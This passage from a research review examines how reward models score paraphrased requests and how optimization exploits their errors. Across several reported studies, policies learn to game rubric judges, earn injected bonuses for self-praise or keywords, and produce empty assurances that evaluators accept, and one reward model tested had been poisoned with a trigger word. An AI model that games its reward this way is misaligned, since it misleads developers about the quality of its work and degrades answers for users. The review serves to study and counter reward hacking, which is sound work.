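Arora and colleagues tried to make a policy robust to rewording by separating language from movement. A text encoder turns the command into a short series of discrete codes, and the rest of the policy receives only those codes. They trained the encoder on about 27,000 paraphrases written by a language model, with an objective that encourages it to give paraphrases matching codes. The policy succeeded on 91.4% of the original commands and 81.1% of the commands in LIBERO-Para.

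On a 200-item sample from LIBERO-Para, SmolVLA succeeded on 8% of items and the new policy on 78.5%. The paraphrase data alone doesn't explain this difference, because fine-tuning SmolVLA on the same data raised its success only to 36.5%. It also lowered SmolVLA's success on original commands from 83% to 67%.

When the encoder produced the right codes, which it did for 84.5% of the paraphrases, the policy succeeded as often as with the original commands. When it produced the codes of another task, the policy failed all 181 times. For example, 34 paraphrases called the cabinet a "sideboard", and the encoder gave 32 of them the codes for putting the bowl on the plate. A reward model with the same fault would give full reward to a robot that put the bowl in the wrong place.

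The 4,092 new sentences express only ten commands, which limits how general the result is. Arora and colleagues note that matching each sentence to the nearest of the ten might also work, although they didn't test this. They removed exact copies of the test sentences from the training data, but a test sentence could still be made up entirely of words seen in training.

### What the three treatments predict

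Suppose a reward model has learned to score "pick up the blue marker" and then meets three new commands. How it scores them should depend on how its developer treats differences in wording:

| Treatment | New synonym: "grasp and lift the blue marker" | New intent: "pick up the green marker" | Vague request: "pick up the marker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove differences | the same scores, if training covered similar rewordings | may still favor the blue marker | one fixed ranking, probably for the most common meaning |
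| Represent a distribution | similar average scores, with more spread if the words are unfamiliar | correct only if the distribution moves toward "green" | a wide spread that covers both markers |
| Infer the intent | the same intent, unless the model has learned a false distinction | correct only if the model can represent the new intent | probability divided between the markers, or a question |

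Researchers have tested the predictions about synonyms most, mainly for the treatment that removes differences between wordings. Results from the policy by Arora and colleagues support the prediction that training on paraphrases helps with new ones, though the "sideboard" error shows how it can fail. In the reWordBench experiments on reward models, the benefit of a consistency penalty carried over to kinds of changes the penalty hadn't covered, although those experiments trained on reworded responses. LOReL did fairly well on new synonyms without using any of the three treatments in full. Its training added random noise to each command's embedding, which is a little like giving every command a distribution of the same width. However, the rephrasing test doesn't isolate the effect of that noise.

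Testing this directly on a modern reward model would take little work. Lee and colleagues already have 2,831 examples checked by people, many with commands that the robot didn't fulfill. Adding two paraphrases of each command would show whether the score stays the same when only the wording changes and still falls when the intended behavior changes.

Most evidence on new intents comes from new combinations of familiar parts, such as BabyAI's unseen tasks. The policy by Arora and colleagues also completed 48.8% of 160 commands that joined two familiar tasks, without having seen any such pair demonstrated. None of these studies compares the three treatments on the same new intents. They also don't test whether stronger training for invariance makes a reward model more likely to confuse a new intent with an old one, as the arithmetic of a consistency penalty suggests.

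Vague requests have had the least testing. The closest case is in *Masked IRL*, where a robot arm received the command "Stay away" and inferred from a demonstration what to avoid. The main advantage of benchmarks in simulation is that the simulator can check whether the robot succeeded, but this requires a precise definition of success, so they mostly leave vague commands out. A simulator can check whether the robot lifted the blue marker, but if the command is "pick up the marker", someone first has to decide whether lifting the green one counts.

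## How optimization exploits scores that depend on wording

Small scoring errors matter more once a system chooses responses by their scores. On a fixed test set, a reward model's errors affect good and bad responses alike and partly cancel out. But best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favor high-scoring responses, whether they score high because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

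### Selecting responses by their errors

Suppose a policy writes 64 equally good replies to "Explain it simply", and the reward model scores each one at its true quality plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Best-of-64 keeps the reply with the largest error. If the errors follow a bell curve, that error averages about $2.3s$, compared with $1.0s$ for best-of-4 and $3.2s$ for best-of-1,000. With $s$ at 0.5 points, the best-of-64 winner's score overstates its quality by about 1.2 points, which is most of the 1.5-point gap between reply A (plain, adult) and reply B (the castle story).

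Real replies differ in quality, so selection also finds better ones. If quality and error are independent and both have standard deviation $s$, the reply chosen by best-of-64 is on average $1.66s$ better than a typical reply, and the reward model overrates it by another $1.66s$. Its real lead is therefore half its lead in score. A reward model with no error would choose a reply $2.34s$ better than a typical one, on average.

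In this simple model, drawing more replies still improves quality on average. Reinforcement learning can do worse because it changes what the policy writes. If the reward model greatly overrates some unusual kind of reply, training makes that kind common, and quality can fall while the score rises.

### What averaging over wordings removes

A developer can score each reply under several paraphrases of the request and use the average. If each of $k$ scores has error variance $s^2$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the error variance of the average is

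$$\frac{s^2\,(1+(k-1)c)}{k} = c\,s^2 + \frac{(1-c)\,s^2}{k}$$

The term $c\,s^2$ comes from errors that all the wordings share, and the other term comes from errors specific to each wording. Only the latter shrinks as $k$ grows. The table shows the effect on best-of-64 when $c = 0.5$:

| Wordings averaged | Standard deviation of the error | Error picked up if all replies are equally good | Quality gained if quality varies by $s$ |
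|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00s$ | $2.34s$ | $1.66s$ |
| 4 | $0.79s$ | $1.85s$ | $1.84s$ |
| 16 | $0.73s$ | $1.71s$ | $1.89s$ |
| Unlimited | $0.71s$ | $1.66s$ | $1.91s$ |

Using four wordings brings most of the possible benefit, and no number of paraphrases removes the rest of the error. For example, a reward model that overrates replies ending with a friendly offer of more help will probably do so under both "Explain it simply" and "Use plain language".

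*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight scores from the same judging prompt. This reduces the noise from random sampling, but it doesn't remove an error caused by the prompt's wording, because that error affects all eight scores.

Subasic and colleagues combined verdicts from different wordings and report that this makes judges much more robust. Using all five wordings costs five times as much as using one, but a selective version achieved 86% of the robustness at about twice the cost of a single prompt. However, verdicts from different wordings can agree more closely without becoming more accurate if they share the remaining errors.

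The closest measurement of how much error different wordings share comes from a study of different judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one entails the other, and took the majority of 100 human labels for each pair as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, averaging nine judges reduces error variance only as much as averaging 2.2 independent ones would, and even an unlimited number would reduce it less than 2.6 independent ones would. All nine models were wrong about 51 of the pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

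The panel of nine models was still equivalent to only two to two and a half independent judges when Kohli changed the prompt or the dataset. Paraphrases scored by a single reward model probably share more of their errors than nine different models do, because the same weights produce every score. The correlation between their errors may therefore be higher than 0.5.

### Why agreement can mislead

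It is tempting to trust a score that stays the same under every paraphrase. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this can be a mistake. Disagreement among $k$ scores measures only the errors they don't share, and its expected size is

$$s^2\,(1-c)\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

With four wordings and $s = 1$, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the expected disagreement from 0.375 to 0.075 but raises the error variance of the average from 0.625 to 0.925. The average is therefore less accurate, even though the closer agreement makes the scores look more trustworthy.

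Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't be used to detect a shared error. If a reply scores 2 under every wording, its true quality might be 2, or it might be 1 with a shared error of 1. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a verified answer or a human judgment. Using a stronger judge is less reliable, because when the judge is wrong, the other scores would all appear to share an error.

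Their theory also gives an upper limit on the error from a finite search. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the expected error of the reply selected from $n$ replies is at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations of the averaged error, plus any constant offset for the request. Ignoring the offset, the limit is 2.9 standard deviations for 64 replies, slightly above the 2.3 expected if errors follow a bell curve. It rises slowly, to 4.1 for 4,096 replies. The limit doesn't apply if training leads the policy to produce replies with larger errors than those in the original calibration.

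### Preferences that flip under small edits

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for such errors directly. It takes pairs of responses that a reward model ranks correctly and edits them, trying to keep their meaning, until the ranking reverses. Some edits are paraphrases, and others add a sentence of praise or warning. The four models tested include two of the highest-scoring on RewardBench and one that other researchers had poisoned. For the poisoned model, the study also inserts a trigger word into the prompt.

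The paper attributes the reversals to features that predict preferences in ordinary data but change under harmless edits. To find them, it uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. On a set of conversations about harmful topics, a classifier using these features distinguished paraphrased pairs from originals with 92% to 95% accuracy. The same kind of classifier using the model's raw activity was 51% to 56% accurate, close to guessing.

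The paper tested two repairs for paraphrases. The more successful one leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a small learned correction to its score. It restored the right ranking for 20.5% to 82.1% of the pairs flipped by paraphrases, depending on the model and dataset, and for 81.3% to 100% of the pairs flipped by added sentences.

The repair also reversed some correct rankings. For one Skywork model, it fixed 20.5% of the paraphrased pairs from the harmful-topics data but broke 6.2% of the originals. On data like these, it would help overall only if such paraphrases made up more than about 23% of the pairs. The model's accuracy on a broader benchmark hardly changed.

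These results show that the errors exist, but not how often they occur, because the search kept only edits that succeeded. Some edits may also change which response people prefer, since a warning that a response "may be harmful or misleading" gives readers a reason to trust it less. The paraphrases changed only the responses, so they don't show how stable the rankings are when a user rewords a request. The study also didn't train a policy against the repaired models, so it didn't test whether optimization would find errors that the correction had left.

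### Training against a rubric

Two studies from 2026 follow this search during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three leading models from different companies then checked the same responses against the same rubrics.

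Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that a response had newly satisfied according to the training judge. They counted a credit as wrong if all three reference models rejected it:

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

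With the weak judge, the policy's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, it was still improving when training ended.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the other judge, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They credited a criterion when the response met only part of it (36%), when it merely implied what the criterion required (35%), or when it said something related but less specific (29%). For example, a judge might credit a response that meets only half of "Explains what a vaccine shows the immune system and how the body remembers it". Rewording the criteria probably wouldn't prevent these errors, since a paraphrase of this one would still contain two requirements.

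Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that better judging can't solve. The three reference models preferred the responses of the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's responses on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

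About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Every faithful paraphrase of such a rubric has the same imbalance, so a developer could average the scores from a hundred paraphrases and still train the policy to write long answers with more false statements.

The other study, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), adds a known error to the reward so that its effects are easy to see. Responses received a bonus of 0.5 if they had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format or praise for themselves. The study tested four features on two datasets, one of instruction-following tasks and one of health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to earn the bonus while the score without the bonus stalled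 or fell. This pattern began between steps 68 and 478.

The policy began exploiting a feature sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good responses. In the instruction-following data, the rewarded words were slightly more common in successful responses early in training, and the policy began exploiting them at step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful responses, and the policy began exploiting it at step 478. There were only six runs, but the pattern held within both datasets. This is a problem for developers because a feature that usually accompanies good responses is also hard to recognize as an error in ordinary preference data.

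An error that was discovered late still did harm. The original model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark. Training raised the score to 47.4 without a bonus but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

Both studies also describe ways to detect when training goes wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compare the probability the policy assigns to a rubric-guided response with and without the rubric in its context. This measure and the reference models' scores peaked within 100 steps of each other. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Stopping training when hacking is detected limits the damage but doesn't correct the error in the reward.

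### Several evaluators and a few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested whether a group of evaluators could prevent this kind of failure. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems without giving it the answers. An evaluator read each solution along with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability it assigned to "Yes". When the model being trained was also the evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%.

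When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was right. Averaging the scores of four evaluators, three of which were separate models with fixed weights, made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The policy learned to produce forms of empty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

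Giving the evaluator a few known answers helped far more. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and when they did so for 1%, accuracy declined slightly. This fits the proof that detecting a shared error requires outside information. This method is harder to apply to explanations, which have no single correct answer. However, a developer could have people judge a small share of the replies during training.

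### Changing the criteria at every step

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make the reward a moving target. At each training step, they remove a random share of a rubric's criteria and score all the responses to a prompt on those that remain. They trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score separate benchmarks throughout. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

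| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria hardly changed the policy's peak performance, but it slowed the later decline without stopping it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Each condition had only one run, but the gap persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data.

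The benefit is partial, perhaps because dropout makes the reward for a one-criterion trick less reliable without making it smaller on average. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single heavily weighted criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second of 1. Yang and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

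Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. With four copies, the chance that all disappear is about 6%. The researchers therefore tried *Block Dropout*, which groups criteria with similar text and drops each group together. This further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size. Adding paraphrases of a criterion to a rubric would therefore weaken dropout unless the developer grouped them.

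A similar method for wording would score the responses at each training step under a different paraphrase of the request. Errors specific to one wording would then act as noise, and the policy would have little chance to learn them. The average incentive would be the same as with a mean over all the paraphrases, but each response would need only one score. Errors common to the paraphrases would remain in the reward at every step. The method also wouldn't help with best-of-n, which selects only once.

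### What an invariant model still gets wrong

Training a reward model to ignore rewording can remove wording-specific errors before selection. At best, this works as well as averaging scores over unlimited paraphrases, but it requires only one score. If errors across paraphrases have a correlation of 0.5, this would halve the error variance. In reWordBench, the penalized model made better best-of-64 selections, which fits this account, although that model was trained on reworded responses.

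Invariance to wording also removes a warning sign. If a poor reply scores 4.3 under "Explain it simply" and 1.0 under "Use plain language", the developer can see from the difference that something is wrong. An invariant model might give the reply 2.1 under both. The remaining error is smaller, but the developer can no longer detect it by comparing paraphrases.

### Mean, lowest and penalized scores

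A system that keeps several scores, or a distribution, can combine them cautiously by using the lowest score or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose a user wants a plain explanation of vaccines for an adult, and a reward model scores replies under three equivalent wordings. Reply F is vague, but the model overrates it under one wording. Reply G is also vague, and the model overrates it under all three because of its repeated assurances that everything is simple.

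| | A: plain, adult | F: overrated once | G: overrated always |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| "Explain it simply" | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| "Use plain language" | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| "Write for someone with no background in this" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Lowest score | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.97 | 0.89 | 2.4 |

Between A and F, the wrong reply has a slightly higher mean score, but both cautious rules select the right one. If G is available, every rule selects it. The cautious rules, risk-averse scoring and PURM's measure of uncertainty all rely on scores varying where the model is wrong. Training against a cautious score even favors replies like G, because the policy gets the most reward from errors that don't vary.

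When errors are specific to a wording, the mean can work better than the lowest score. F has one unusually large error, but if errors follow a bell curve, taking the lowest of four scores discards useful information. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, choosing by the lowest score in best-of-64 would gain about $1.77s$ of quality, compared with $1.84s$ for the mean and $1.66s$ for a single wording.

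In a test on real models, the rule for combining scores made little difference. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models score 32 solutions to each of 120 math problems. The solutions came from a small model that rarely solved such problems, and 44 problems had at least one correct solution. Choosing by the mean score found a correct solution for 12 problems, the lowest score and a variance-penalized score found one for 13 each, and the best single reward model found one for 9. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Using five reward models instead of one improved the selections by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over all possible groups.

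When a request has two meanings, strongly risk-averse scoring can favor a muddled compromise, as it did with reply E for "Explain it like I'm twelve." A policy trained on such scores would learn to write bland replies.

A better rule would treat variation between wordings differently from variation between intents. It could take a cautious score over the equivalent wordings of each intent, then average those scores, weighting each by the probability of its intent. This would reject F without favoring E. It would still choose G, and the developer would need to know which wordings are equivalent.

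### Profiting from the easiest reading

A reward model that infers intents lets the policy exploit scoring errors under any of them. The model averages a reply's scores across intents, weighted by their probability, so a large error under one reading can outweigh accurate scores under the others. Suppose reply H is an overdone children's story that is worth 0.5 to everyone, but the model scores it at 5.0 for a child. With a 40% chance of the literal reading, in which the reader is a child, H scores $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 5.0 = 2.3$ and beats A's 1.4. H would beat A whenever the model assigned the literal reading a probability above 25%.

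The policy would then learn to write for children because the score for that reading is the easiest to raise, whether or not most users want that. Limiting the range of scores under each reading would help. With a cap of 2.0, H would score only 1.1.

The problem is worse if a judge infers the intent after reading the reply, because a castle story might lead the judge to infer that the user wanted one. B would then score 2.0 as a story for a child and A would score 2.0 as an explanation for an adult, so the reward would no longer favor what the user probably meant. A developer can avoid this by setting the probabilities of the intents before the judge reads any replies and using the same probabilities for every reply.

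The closest experimental evidence is about criteria that are easier to satisfy than their author intended. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The paper's method looks for such gaps before training. One agent writes poor responses that satisfy the rubric, a judge confirms that they are poor, and another agent revises the criteria.

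The revised rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly by the same language model. Policies trained with the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. These policies were trained on explicit criteria, so the experiments don't test a reward model that infers intents. In the main experiments, the same language model also wrote the poor responses, judged them and repaired the rubrics. This is circular in the same way as letting a model check its own paraphrases.
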